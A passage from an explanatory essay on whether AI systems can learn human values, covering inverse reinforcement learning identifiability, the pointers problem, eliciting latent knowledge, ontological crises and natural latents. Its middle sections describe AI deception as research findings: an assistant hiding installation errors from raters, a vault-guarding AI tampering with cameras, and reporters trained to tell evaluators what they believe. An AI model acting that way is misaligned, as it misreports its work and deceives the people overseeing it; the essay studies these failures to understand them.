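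Two other explanations fit equally well. She may prefer coffee by 1.39 but tend to pick the worse option, with probabilities proportional to exp(−V). Or she may have no preference and pick tea with probability 0.8 out of habit. Under all three explanations, any particular sequence of eight teas and two coffees has probability 0.8⁸ × 0.2², or about 0.0067. The probabilities are also equal for sequences of any other length, so watching her choose more drinks doesn't change the observer's odds between the explanations.

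In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) separate the task of estimating a person's policy, which is the probability of each action in each situation, from the task of inferring the reward from that policy. An observer can estimate the policy by counting how often the person takes each action in each situation, provided that every situation comes up often enough. Inferring the reward remains just as hard when the observer knows the policy perfectly.

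Assuming that people never make mistakes doesn't make the reward identifiable either. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, one of them is always the reward that is zero everywhere, because every policy then earns the same total and is therefore optimal. Early algorithms avoided this answer by looking for the reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This rule is sensible, but the designers supplied it rather than inferring it from the behaviour.

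### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe behaviour as the product of two things. One is a reward function R, which represents what the person wants. The other is a planner p, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy, and which includes all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. If π is the person's policy, then

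p(R) = π.

The observer sees π and has to find both p and R. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation, so that a shortage of data is not an obstacle.

For any policy π and any reward function, there is a planner that turns that reward function into π, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always return π. Observing behaviour therefore cannot rule out any reward function unless the observer assumes something about the planner.

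Three of the pairs that fit are especially simple. The table applies them, along with the everyday explanation, to a man who sleeps through his alarm and misses a job interview.

| Explanation | Planner | Reward | Why he missed the interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday | Makes some mistakes | Higher if he gets the job | He wanted the job and overslept |
| Fully rational | Always picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever he actually does, 0 for anything else | He wanted to miss it |
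| Fully anti-rational | Always picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever he actually does, 0 for anything else | Missing it was the worst thing he could do |
| Indifferent | Ignores the reward | 0 for everything | He didn't care |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the last three pairs degenerate. All four pairs predict the same behaviour, including what he would do at the next interview. But a system designed to help him would treat him very differently depending on which pair it used. Under the second it would leave him alone, and under the third it would try to stop whatever he was about to do.

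Not knowing which pair is right can lead to large losses. Armstrong and Mindermann apply the theorem about false reward readings from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. They replace the readings with the person's policy, because it is a distorted version of what the person would do if they were perfectly rational. Whatever a system does, its loss may then be at least half of the worst possible. For example, a robot that doesn't know which drink the tea drinker prefers risks an average loss of at least 0.69 a drink, half of the 1.39 at stake.

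This supports step 4 of the sceptical argument much better than the scorpion did. The man's wish for the job affects almost everything he does that week, so his behaviour provides plenty of evidence of it. But a learner that has only that behaviour can also explain it with a different wish and a different planner.

### Why preferring simple explanations doesn't help

When several hypotheses fit the data equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. A learner could do the same by giving simpler pairs a higher prior probability. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. They argue that a learner with this preference would still choose a degenerate pair.

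A program can produce the policy from any pair that fits by applying the planner to the reward. This takes only a few extra instructions, so no fitting pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. Each degenerate pair also takes only a few instructions to build from the policy. The indifferent pair, for instance, needs only the policy, a zero reward, and an instruction to ignore that reward. The degenerate pairs are therefore about as simple as any fitting pair can be.

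As an invented example, suppose the shortest program for a person's policy is 1,000,000 bits long and each of these conversions takes 100 bits. Every pair that fits the policy is then at least 999,900 bits long, and a degenerate pair is at most 1,000,100. If the pair that people would consider reasonable is 1,001,000 bits long, it is at least 900 bits longer than a degenerate one. A learner that halves the prior probability for every extra bit would assign the degenerate pair at least 2⁹⁰⁰ times the probability of the reasonable one.

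This depends on the reasonable pair being longer, which Armstrong and Mindermann offer as a conjecture. They argue that such a pair must contain information that isn't in the policy. In one experiment, the amount people were willing to pay for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers. The policy includes what each person would pay. A reasonable pair must also include how much of each price is a mistake, and why the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. They also point out that people have studied rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple rule that separates preferences from mistakes, which is evidence, though not proof, that no such rule exists.

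Their other result doesn't depend on the conjecture. If the pair (p, R) fits a policy, so does (−p, −R), in which the person wants the opposite and the planner reverses those wants. The two minus signs add very little code, so even if the reasonable pair were the simplest of all, a preference for simplicity would hardly distinguish it from a pair with the opposite values.

Both results depend on the programming language, because one could invent a language in which the right pair can be written as a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that the conversions be short. This seems fair, since nobody could design the special language without already knowing the answer. Other measures of simplicity don't help much. The degenerate pairs remain simple even when a program's running time is counted as well as its length, at least if a planner can read the code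 of the reward function. Limiting only the reward's complexity favours the indifferent pair, whose reward is zero, and limiting only the planner's complexity favours the other two. Some people have suggested requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex, which excludes all three, but a learner could still use one degenerate pair in half of all situations and another in the rest.

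Evolution does not rule out the anti-rational pair, because the anti-rational man behaves exactly like the everyday one and so is just as likely to survive. Evolution would count against him only if the observer assumed that he wants to survive, so that doing what was worst for him would mean dying. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss a more careful appeal to evolution, which treats human biases as good ways of using limited brainpower in the environments where people evolved. They think this approach could in theory supply a prior over planners, but that it would be extremely difficult to carry out and wrongly assumes that people's goals roughly match what evolution selects for.

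### What observers can recover if they know the planner

Much of this ambiguity disappears if the observer knows the planner. Cao and colleagues assume that the agent maximises its reward plus a bonus for varied behaviour, so that it takes every action with some probability. They also assume that the observer knows the size of the bonus, λ, the effect of every action, and the discount factor γ, the weight on a reward one step later. Their first theorem describes every reward that fits a policy π:

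f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)].

Here f(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, v(s) is the total that the agent can expect from state s onwards, and E[v(s′)] is the average value of v in the next state. The observer can choose v freely. With n states and k actions, a reward function consists of nk numbers. The policy supplies only n(k − 1), because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so n numbers stay free.

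To see what this freedom means, take someone who can stay at home or walk to a café and, once there, can stay or walk home. Her discount factor is 0.9. Now suppose that, on top of whatever else she values, going to the café earns her an extra 9, each further step there costs her 1, and leaving costs her 10. If she goes and stays for ever, the extras add up to

9 − (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + …) = 9 − 9 = 0.

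If she goes and comes straight back, the extras add up to 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0. Every plan that starts at home gets the same extra total, so the extras never affect what she does. Nobody watching her could tell whether she enjoys arriving at the café and hates leaving it, or feels nothing about either. Such extras are called potential shaping, because they come from giving each state a number (here 10 for the café and 0 for home) and rewarding changes in it.

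The extras stop cancelling if her discount factor changes. At 0.5, a quick visit adds 9 − 0.5 × 10 = 4, while staying at home adds nothing, so someone with the extras would visit more often than someone without them. Cao and colleagues' second theorem generalises this. If an observer sees the policies of two agents with the same reward, but with different discount factors or in sufficiently different environments, the two policies together fix the reward up to an added constant, which doesn't affect behaviour. In the café example, any two different discount factors are enough, but elsewhere they may not be. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that a second environment fails to help when one set of extras in the first environment and another set in the second would change the reward in the same way.

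These conditions are hard to meet with people. An observer can't change a person's discount factor, and two people with different discount factors probably don't have identical values. The calculation can also magnify small errors in the estimated policies if the two environments are too similar. The theorem applies only once the observer has assumed a planner. If both agents were instead anti-rational and had the opposite values, their policies wouldn't change in either environment, so varying the environment can't solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem.

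Some of the remaining ambiguity is harmless. As long as the environment and the discount factor stay the same, the café extras don't change which plan is best, so a system that got them wrong would still give the right help. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) generalise this idea in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, where a source of data is good enough for a task if all the rewards that fit the data lead to the same result in that task. Most of the sources they study meet this condition when the task is to find the best policy in the environment the data came from.

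Perfectly consistent comparisons fail the test because they reveal the order of someone's preferences but not their strength. Suppose someone always picks tea over coffee and coffee over water. If water is worth 0 to her and coffee 1, tea could be worth 1.1 or 10. An even chance of tea or water is then worth either 0.55 or 5, so a system can't tell whether to serve her that gamble or a certain coffee. Her choices reveal more if they are noisy, because how often she picks tea shows how strongly she prefers it. Skalse and colleagues stress that this requires the noise to have exactly the Boltzmann form and enough data to measure each probability exactly.

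The test is much harder to pass if the system will use the reward in a new environment. Imagine a vending machine with one button, which delivers tea half the time and coffee half the time. By observing when a customer presses it, a learner works out that a press is worth 2 to him. Tea may be worth 4 and coffee 0, or the other way round. On a new machine that delivers tea nine times in ten, a press would be worth 3.6 in the first case and 0.4 in the second. If tea is worth 124.5 and coffee −120.5, a press is still worth 2 on the old machine but 100 on the new one. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the chances of different results have changed, even slightly, rewards that fit the old data can give an action any value.

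The obvious remedy is to let the customer choose between a cup of tea and a cup of coffee, and Skalse and colleagues likewise suggest combining data from several environments. They reach a more pessimistic result than Cao and colleagues partly because they let the reward depend on what an action leads to. Cao and colleagues attach the reward only to the state and the action, so pressing the button has a single value that doesn't need to be divided between tea and coffee.

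Research from 2025 and 2026 works within these limits. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the identifiability result to much more general sets of states and actions, and finds that the reward is still fixed only up to potential shaping and changes to the reward for events that never happen. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes two conventions for choosing one reward from all those that fit, one from econometrics and one from machine learning. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a least-squares rule to choose. Researchers who use the same convention get the same answer from the same data, but they can't tell from it whether the woman really hates leaving the café.

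*Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) sets a lower goal for situations in which several agents respond to one another. Its learner needs only a reward that leads to approximately the same best responses as the true reward. Even finding such a reward can be impossible if the learner has watched the agents follow just one fixed pair of policies.

### When the model of choice is wrong

Observers of real people don't know the planner, so they have to pick a model and hope that it is close. A wrong model can still fit the behaviour well, so they can't count on a poor fit to reveal a mistake. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that a standard model, maximum entropy, can explain any policy that gives every action some probability. If the model is wrong, the method still returns a well-defined reward, but it may not be the person's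 own. Similarly, if the tea drinker picks tea out of habit, the Boltzmann model will still assign her a preference of 1.39 and fit her choices perfectly.

In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) work out which mistakes in a learner's model of behaviour do no harm. They study the three most common models: perfect optimality, Boltzmann rationality, and a model with a bonus for varied behaviour. If the learner has to rank every plan correctly, no mistake is safe when it assumes perfect optimality. Under the other two models, it can safely be wrong only about how noisy the person is. For example, if the tea drinker's β is really 2, her preference for tea is 0.69 rather than 1.39, but she still prefers tea and the ranking of every plan stays the same.

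Small mistakes can lead to large errors, even if a learner only needs a ranking that is nearly right. Suppose the extras in the café example are a thousand times larger, so that going there earns 9,000 and leaving costs 10,000. At a discount factor of 0.9, they still cancel, so a woman with these extras and a woman without them behave identically, and a learner will infer the same reward for both. But suppose the learner thinks the discount factor is 0.89 and plans for them on that basis. A quick visit then adds 9,000 − 8,900 = 100 for the first woman and nothing for the second. The best plans for the two women now differ, so the learner must be badly wrong about at least one of them.

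Skalse and Abate prove that any error in the assumed discount factor, however small, can for some rewards lead the learner to infer a reward almost unrelated to the true one. The same is true of errors about what each action leads to. The result applies to any model that can't detect potential shaping, including all three standard ones. Those three also assume a constant discount factor, whereas many experiments suggest that people discount the near future more steeply than the distant future.

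These are worst cases, and some of them are strange. Few people have hidden feelings about a café that are thousands of times stronger than anything they show. Skalse and Abate also prove that an arbitrarily small change in the observed behaviour can produce the largest possible error. If the tea drinker picked tea 50.1 per cent of the time and the observer recorded 49.9 per cent, the observer would get her preference backwards, but she would hardly care. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their proof relies on people who are almost indifferent, and that it would be natural to exclude them. They also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of human choice caused large errors, but the errors shrank as the models improved. A better model is therefore worth having, though nobody can guarantee how much it will help.

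### Adding human judgement

People work out one another's preferences every day, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann note that their theorem applies to people as much as to machines, and conclude that people must share some assumptions they didn't learn from observation alone. These assumptions, which they call normative, include beliefs about which preferences are likely and what counts as a mistake. One example is the assumption that people usually choose what they like, which rules out the anti-rational tea drinker but not the one who drinks tea out of habit.

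Asking a woman whether she prefers tea or coffee is the easiest way to find out, but her answer is also behaviour, so her policy already includes it. If she were anti-rational and wanted coffee, she would order tea and say that she prefers it. A listener who takes her answer as evidence is assuming that people usually know what they like and say so. That assumption is reasonable for drinks but less reliable for harder questions, because people's reports of their own values can change with the order of the questions, and people have blind spots about their own biases.

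Brain data could do more, because the theorem covers only behaviour, and two people who behave identically may have different processes inside. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker player, Alice, who holds a very strong hand and has to call or fold. Bob can beat her only with one unlikely pair of cards, but he has been betting as if he had it. Alice may want the money, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him. If she calls because her cards give her a better than even chance, she wants the money, but if she calls because Bob's confidence has convinced her that she will lose, she wants to flatter him.

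An observer who could read Alice's thoughts as a computer program could tell which it was, provided that the variable labelled as her chance of winning really represented that. Brain activity has no labels, so somebody has to decide which activity represents a belief about winning and which represents a hope, and that requires judging what Alice is thinking.

Some people object that a person knows their own preferences, so a perfect copy of their brain must contain that information, and a system that studied the copy should be able to find it. Armstrong replies that preferences are an interpretation of a brain, not a further fact about it. Even if each person has a single true set of preferences, which is disputed, he thinks a system would need at least a few labelled examples, such as "this person is happy" or "this person failed to get what they wanted", to recognise them among everything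 else in the brain. Access to the brain only reduces the number of labels needed.

The same answer applies to the suggestion that a system should simply copy theory of mind, the ability people use to work out what others believe and want. A system could certainly learn to predict the judgements people make with it. Surveys can show, for example, whether most people would say that the man overslept by mistake. But the designers have to decide whether the system should treat those judgements as the standard for what he wants, because no survey can settle that.

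The planner problem is a serious objection to the hope that a system could learn human values by watching people, with no human judgement built in. It is a much weaker objection to value learning in general, because designers have to write the learning rule anyway, and they can include an instruction to treat people's considered judgements as evidence of what they want. Step 5 of the sceptical argument needs a part of the target that nobody can write and no system can learn. The planner problem doesn't show that such a part exists, because designers can at least partly fill in what behaviour leaves open. Armstrong himself suspects that a few assumptions would be enough, though more than some optimists believe, because a system that had the basics right could use the large amount of data people produce. Nobody has yet shown how many assumptions it would take. According to Skalse and Abate,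 an attempt by Shah and colleagues in 2019 to learn the planner from data ran into significant practical difficulties.

Building a judgement about what someone wanted into a system is less of a problem when most people share that judgement. Almost everyone would say that the man who overslept wanted the job. Advertising is less clear. Suppose a system shows someone a manipulative advertisement and they buy the product. They may have wanted it all along, or the advertisement may have pushed them into buying something they didn't want. A system that assumes people buy what they want will count every successful manipulation as giving the customer what they wanted, and so will have an incentive to manipulate more.

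People sometimes disagree about what counts as a mistake. Slovic and Tversky studied the Allais paradox, a choice between gambles in which many people break a standard rule of rational choice. Their participants disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. Miller found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. A programmer who corrects a system's reading of such a case is teaching it their own view, though they may think they are fixing a bug.

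## Values that refer to a person's own picture of the world

A learner that could distinguish a person's preferences from her mistakes would still have to work out what the preferences refer to. This is easy in the case of the tea drinker, because she and the observer mean the same thing by a cup of tea. It is harder when a woman wants her brother to be happy. Her idea of happiness is part of her model of the world, and a system built to help her needs something in its own model that corresponds to it.

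The alignment researcher John Wentworth calls this *The Pointers Problem*. People's ideas seem to them to point to real things. Wentworth asks what those ideas correspond to, if anything, in the world or in another agent's model of it, and what "correspond" should mean. He considers this problem the main conceptual obstacle to getting AI systems to pursue human values.

### Caring about what nobody observes

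A latent variable is a quantity in someone's model of the world that they infer and never observe directly. Eyes receive light, for instance, and the brain infers a tree. Wentworth models a person as an agent who picks the action a with the highest value of

E[u(Z) | a].

Here Z stands for the latent variables a person cares about, u is the value she places on them, and E is an average according to her own beliefs. If she wants her brother to be happy, a system that merely convinces her that he is happy has not given her what she wants. But she can act only on her estimate of Z, so her behaviour shows only how she values things as she believes them to be.

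She may never estimate some of these variables. Suppose she values the sum of her brother's happiness and that of a stranger in Mumbai. A birthday present would raise her brother's happiness from 6 to 8. If the stranger's happiness is s, the sum rises from 6 + s to 8 + s, a gain of 2 whatever s is, so she can choose the present without thinking about the stranger. Someone who didn't care about the stranger would choose it too, and a learner can't tell the two people apart from choices that leave the stranger unaffected. This supports step 4 of the sceptical argument, but only for a learner limited to observing her ordinary choices. She could say that she cares about strangers, and the ambitious learner could place her in a simulated world where she can help this one.

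She may also be unable to tell from her data the value of a variable that she does think about, such as whether a friend who went missing ten years ago is living happily somewhere. As with the plaque on the spacecraft, the only thing she can't know is whether her value is fulfilled. The most difficult variables are those that match nothing in the system's model, or nothing in the world.

### Why ratings reward what looks good

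Wentworth imagines an AI that learns what someone wants by showing her pictures from possible worlds and asking her to rank them. In one world, a genocide is happening in a country that gets little news coverage. She would much prefer a world without it, but she probably won't notice the difference in the pictures. If a few pictures do show mass graves, most likely in news broadcasts, she will rank those worlds low. The AI may then learn that she wants killings to stay out of the news.

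Suppose, using invented numbers, that she values a genocide at −100 points. Preventing it would make the towns in the pictures look poorer, which she values at −10. Keeping reporters out would make the news slightly duller, which she values at −1. When she sees no sign of killing, she still thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that it is happening, so she subtracts 1 point.

| Plan | Her rating of the pictures | Value by her own standards |
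|---|---|---|
| Prevent the genocide | −10 − 1 = −11 | −10 |
| Allow it and keep reporters out | −1 − 1 = −2 | −1 − 100 = −101 |
| Allow it and let reporters in | −100 | −100 |

The hidden genocide gets the best rating even though it has the lowest value. Collecting more ratings wouldn't help, because she would rate the same pictures the same way each time.

The AI could instead describe its possible actions and ask her to rank them. Wentworth points out that she would have to predict all their effects, and she lacks the time and knowledge to do that. Some actions might not fit her model of the world at all, just as genetic engineering would not have fit a premodern thinker's.

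Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, prove a general version of this result for reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this common way of training chatbots, people compare examples of a system's behaviour, and the system learns a reward from their comparisons. Let G(s) be the true value of a course of events s, and let o(s) be the part of it that the rater sees. If what the rater sees depends only on s, with no chance involved, training on unlimited comparisons leads to a different function, up to an added constant:

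G_obs(s) = the rater's average estimate of G after seeing o(s).

Suppose the policy that maximises G_obs is not truly the best, and the truly best policy does not maximise G_obs. Lang and colleagues show that the trained policy must then have at least one of two faults. In deceptive inflation, raters overestimate the trained policy more than they would the best policy. In overjustification, the trained policy sacrifices real value so that raters underestimate it less than they would the best policy. For example, an assistant that installs software can hide its error messages so that a trusting user thinks nothing went wrong. If the user is suspicious of a silent installation, the assistant may instead print a long log that the user didn't want to read.

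Designers could try to correct for what the rater can't see. Lang and colleagues did this with simulated raters in four cases where ordinary training had failed. The correction produced the best policy in three of them, though they attributed one of those successes to luck. Some ambiguity can remain even if the designers know exactly what the rater believes. Suppose a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant was set to hide errors, and the rater thinks the two equally likely. A rater who values both cases at 10 will then give the same ratings as one who values the installation at 20 with errors hidden and 0 otherwise, because both pairs average 10. A system that adopted the wrong pair could learn to treat hiding errors as a goal in itself.

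The rater's values may still be knowable. A genocide leaves plenty of evidence, and an AI that planned how to hide one would have much of that evidence. If the AI reported what was in its model, the rater could rate the worlds correctly.

### Getting the system to report what its model contains

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) is about how to get an AI to report what it knows. In its main example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault. The AI predicts what a camera will show after each possible plan, and chooses a plan whose predicted video people rate highly. A plan that swaps the diamond for a fake, or tampers with the camera, can produce an equally good video. But the AI's model must represent the tampering somewhere to predict that video correctly. The designers therefore add a reporter, a component that reads the model's internal state and answers questions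 such as whether the diamond is still there.

The designers want what Christiano and colleagues call a direct translator. If the model stores what is at each position in space, for example, a direct translator finds the diamond's position and converts it into a human category such as "in the vault" or "in a robber's bag". But training could also produce a human simulator, which predicts what a person would believe after watching the video. If a robber takes the diamond and tampers with the camera undetectably, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is safe.

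The designers can train the reporter only on cases where they know the right answer. In those cases people are right about the diamond, so the two reporters agree and the training data can't distinguish between them. If the labels contain human mistakes, training will favour the human simulator, which reproduces them. Extra sensors would catch some tampering, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to rely on them, since a capable enough AI might find a plan that fools every sensor.

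In early 2022 their organisation, the Alignment Research Center, offered prizes for training methods that would produce the direct translator. Its *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals and 32 prizes, along with a counterexample to each main family of proposals. One family relies on continuity. Suppose a robber raises a screen in front of the camera and plays a film of the diamond on it. People notice the screen if it takes a second to go up, but not if it goes up between two frames. As the screen goes up faster, the human simulator suddenly switches from "stolen" to "safe", while the direct translator keeps giving the same answer. Designers could therefore penalise sudden switches. The counterexample is a model that stores its picture of the world as sentences. Adding the word "not" barely changes the stored text but reverses its meaning, so the direct translator would have to switch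 suddenly too. Such counterexamples show that a method can fail in some conceivable case, but not how often it would fail in practice.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove theorems about this problem. They define an honest answer as the one the agent considers most probable, and they study agents that achieve the highest possible training reward. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict, every such agent will give the evaluator's answers instead of honest ones. The risk remains even if the evaluator makes no mistakes during training. Suppose engineers correctly label all the training code as working or faulty, but would miss subtler faults in other code. Training that does not favour any of the equally successful agents may then produce one that predicts the engineers' labels instead of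 answering honestly.

This second theorem shows that such an outcome is possible, but not how likely it is. It also doesn't rule out methods that look inside the agent, and Friedl and colleagues hope that tools for interpreting a model's internal workings could supply the missing feedback. They also call for benchmarks to test proposed solutions, and for experiments in which researchers deliberately hide knowledge in a model to see whether others can extract it.

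Another recent attempt, *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), trains a language model under weaker and stronger levels of oversight and includes the level in the model's input. After training, designers ask the model for the behaviour that would satisfy an ideal evaluator. The method builds on earlier findings that language models can often estimate whether their own answers are right, and that researchers can find patterns of internal activity that track the truth without labels for which statements are true. These findings make it more plausible that the model has the knowledge designers want to elicit. But no training example comes from an ideal evaluator, so success depends on how the model extrapolates from imperfect evaluators.

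Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent and its developers use the same set of variables, and acknowledge that without a shared set it may be hard even to define an honest answer. In *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center describes the mapping between an AI's model and a human's as the core difficulty.

### When a better model replaces the old one

The same difficulty can arise within a single agent. Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) considers an agent whose goal refers to its ontology, the things and states that its model contains. Suppose the goal is to keep a room at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum model in which atoms are no longer basic objects, the goal may not refer to anything in the new model. The agent then faces an ontological crisis, and can't plan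 until the goal is translated into the new model's terms.

De Blanc's solution is a map φ from the new model to the old one. For each new state s, φ(t | s) is the probability that s corresponds to the old state t. The translated target is

U_new(s) = Σ φ(t | s) U_old(t),

which is the average of the old values. He chooses φ, along with a second map in the other direction, so that each model comes as close as possible to reproducing the other's predictions about observations and the effects of actions.

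He tests this on an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The agent thinks the corridor has four places, but it actually has five. The best map he found matches the two ends exactly, so the agent still goes to the right-hand end. The new middle place corresponds to each of the two old middle places with a probability of about ½. If the goal had been to stand in the second place from the left, the translated goal would assign a value of 1 to the new second place and about 0.5 to the new middle one. That seems reasonable, though it doesn't follow from the original goal that the middle place should count for half.

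De Blanc presents the method as a starting point. It works only when both models have finitely many states and the same sensors and actions, and it takes too much computation for large models. The two models must also resemble each other, which is plausible if both describe the same corridor fairly well.

### The welfare of ghosts

Wentworth's example of someone who values the happiness of ghosts is a harder test, because a better model may contain nothing like a ghost. Suppose a man believes his ancestors' ghosts live in his house, wants them to be happy, and takes a quiet night as a sign that they are. In the system's model, there are no ghosts, and the house creaks when the timber cools. De Blanc doesn't discuss ghosts, but his method gives every new state probabilities over the old ones, so it would have to match the ghosts with something. It might well match happy ghosts with warm timber,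 since both go with quiet nights. The system would then heat the timber and count the ghosts as happy. A poor fit between the two models could warn the designers that something was wrong, but de Blanc gives no rule for when to reject a map.

The system could instead adopt the man's model of the world and burn incense for the ghosts, but a system that plans with a model it has reason to reject will make bad predictions about other things too. Or it could convince him that the ghosts are happy, but he wants them to actually be happy.

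If ghosts are only one of his many concerns, the system can ignore them. Ghosts don't exist, so no plan can affect them. They therefore don't change which plan is best, and his wishes for his children stay the same. But he may burn incense partly for reasons that don't depend on ghosts, such as liking the smell or following his neighbours.

Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, considers a man whose whole morality depends on his belief in ancestral ghosts. He is honest and hard-working because he thinks his ancestors would want him to be. If he learned that there were no ghosts, he might decide that honesty matters for its own sake, or that he owes it to his living relatives, or that it doesn't matter after all. He might not trust his first reaction, and might want time and help to think.

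This example doesn't fit step 4 of the sceptical argument, because the man's value isn't hidden. He can describe it, and the system can learn everything he believes about ghosts. But the system lacks a fact about which real outcomes would satisfy him, and no further evidence about the house can supply one. Step 5 might still be true of such a value, but for another reason. There may be no right target to write or learn until he decides how to revise the value.

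### Concepts that any good model would share

Wentworth thinks cases like the ghosts are fairly rare. According to his natural abstraction hypothesis, most human concepts pick out patterns that any good model of the world would also contain. The concept of a tree is an example. An observer who examines one tree learns a lot about others, so even an alien with a very different model would find the concept useful.

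Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove when such a match is certain. Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two separate portions of a gas but explain them with different latent variables. Alice uses temperature, which at least approximately meets two conditions. Anyone who knows the temperature learns nothing more about one portion by examining the other (mediation), and either portion alone is enough to work out the temperature (redundancy). Wentworth and Lorell call a variable that meets both conditions a natural latent. They prove that any variables Bob uses must determine the temperature, as long as those variables account for everything that connects the two portions.

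This is because the two portions share the information about temperature, so anything that accounts for all they share must include it. Natural latents are also the only variables of this kind that Alice can be sure of translating. Bob could use the complete state of the first portion as his latent variable, because once he knows it, he can learn nothing more about that portion from the second. Alice's variable must therefore be something he can work out from the first portion alone. By the same argument, he must be able to work it out from the second portion alone, which is the redundancy condition.

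Small departures from the conditions cause only small errors. Suppose Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails came up more often. A second batch of 1,000 flips will usually give the same result, so the result is approximately redundant. Wentworth and Lorell calculate that, on average, someone who knows the coin's bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty left about Carol's result, compared with 1 bit for complete uncertainty between heads and tails.

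They also point to evidence that different learners form similar concepts in practice. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, which suggests they already have most of the concepts before they hear the words. Neural networks seem to contain many concepts that people recognise, and different networks seem to develop similar internal representations.

However, natural latents don't always exist. Wentworth and Lorell's examples are physical or statistical, such as temperature and the bias of a die, and don't show that happiness or fairness meets the conditions. People and machines would still have to find out which words refer to which natural latents. A near match could be dangerous if an optimiser relied on it. For example, an AI's concept of a fusion power generator might cover any efficient way of producing fusion power, while an engineer would assume that a generator has safety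 features. For ghosts, Wentworth would want the translation to report an error instead of returning a wrong answer, but he accepts that there is no obviously correct way to handle such errors.

### Using beliefs that people would endorse

Demski doubts that people need a general method of translation, because how to handle a mismatch depends partly on what they want. He argues that an AI should learn a person's prior as well as her values. An AI that has her exact utility function but believes the moon is made of blue cheese could make plans that she has good reason to reject. If she trusts how the AI forms its beliefs, an AI that starts from her prior will trust it too, so in his view using her prior loses nothing.

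People's actual beliefs contain many errors, so Demski means the prior they would endorse on reflection, including their views about how to correct a mistaken belief. He compares this to trusting an expert. A woman may think of her brother's depression as a single hidden condition, while an AI represents it as a group of symptoms that reinforce one another. If the AI aimed to convince her that the depression had gone, it would be fooling her. But she might come to believe that its judgements about depression were more accurate than her own, just as she might trust an outstanding psychiatrist. Demski requires the AI's estimates to be accurate by her own standards and does not require the AI to share her concept of depression.

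Demski's proposal also suggests how to handle the case of the man with the ghosts. People have often had to revise their values after learning that something they cared about didn't exist, and an AI could learn which ways of revising them they approve of. But Demski hasn't turned the proposal into a precise rule. Someone would have to specify what counts as reflection, how long it should last, and what to do if the man would endorse different answers depending on who helped him think. An AI that took part in his reflection could also steer him towards values that are easier to satisfy.

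### One loose model that every hypothesis refines

Kosoy, whose work on imperceptible rewards was discussed earlier, agrees that the AI should use the person's prior, and sketches a mathematical form for it. She starts with a loose model of the world, which gives ranges of probabilities for what may happen next rather than exact figures, and defines the reward on the model's states. Every hypothesis the AI considers must be a more detailed version of this model, with a map from its own states to the loose model's states.

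For example, a loose model of a room might have only two states, warm and cold, with rewards of 1 and 0, and a rough rule that turning on a heater tends to warm the room. A hypothesis about atoms and one about quantum fields would each have many more states, but each would have to classify every state as warm or cold and be consistent with the rule about the heater. The agent can then switch between them without an ontological crisis, because each hypothesis includes a translation from its own states to those of the loose model.

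Kosoy argues that an AI that shares a person's prior can still do better than she does, because it can have different sensors and actions. These can include access to a computer, which in effect lets it consider more hypotheses than she can.

She leaves open how well such an agent can learn when two hypotheses predict the same observations but translate them into different loose states. Her instrumental reward functions avoided this problem by giving indistinguishable situations the same reward. Someone also has to work out what a real person's loose model is, and the agent can never revise it. If the man's loose model has only two states, happy ghosts and unhappy ghosts, every hypothesis must classify each situation as one or the other, so the agent can never conclude that there are no ghosts. The designers could add a state without ghosts, but they would have to give it a value, which the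 man may never have considered.

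## Whether people have settled values to be known

Step 4 of the sceptical argument, that some of what people value is not knowable, assumes that there is something to know. A man who has always believed in his ancestors' ghosts may not know how much he would value a house without them. If he thinks it over and reaches an answer, he may have discovered something that was already true of him, or he may have made up his mind. Some writers accept the assumption and treat values as facts about a person that the person knows only imperfectly. Others argue that people can value only what they can comprehend, which would limit how hidden a person's values could be from them. Still others think that values are partly undetermined, so asking people what they want partly creates the answer.

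### Learning about one's own values

People often talk as if they had been wrong about what they wanted. Someone takes up sailing, finds it dull, and says she only thought she would like it. Wentworth and Lorell take such remarks at face value in *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap* (2024). On this reading, she had a belief about her own values and corrected it when she got new evidence. This differs from merely adapting to her surroundings, which a system can do without representing anything.

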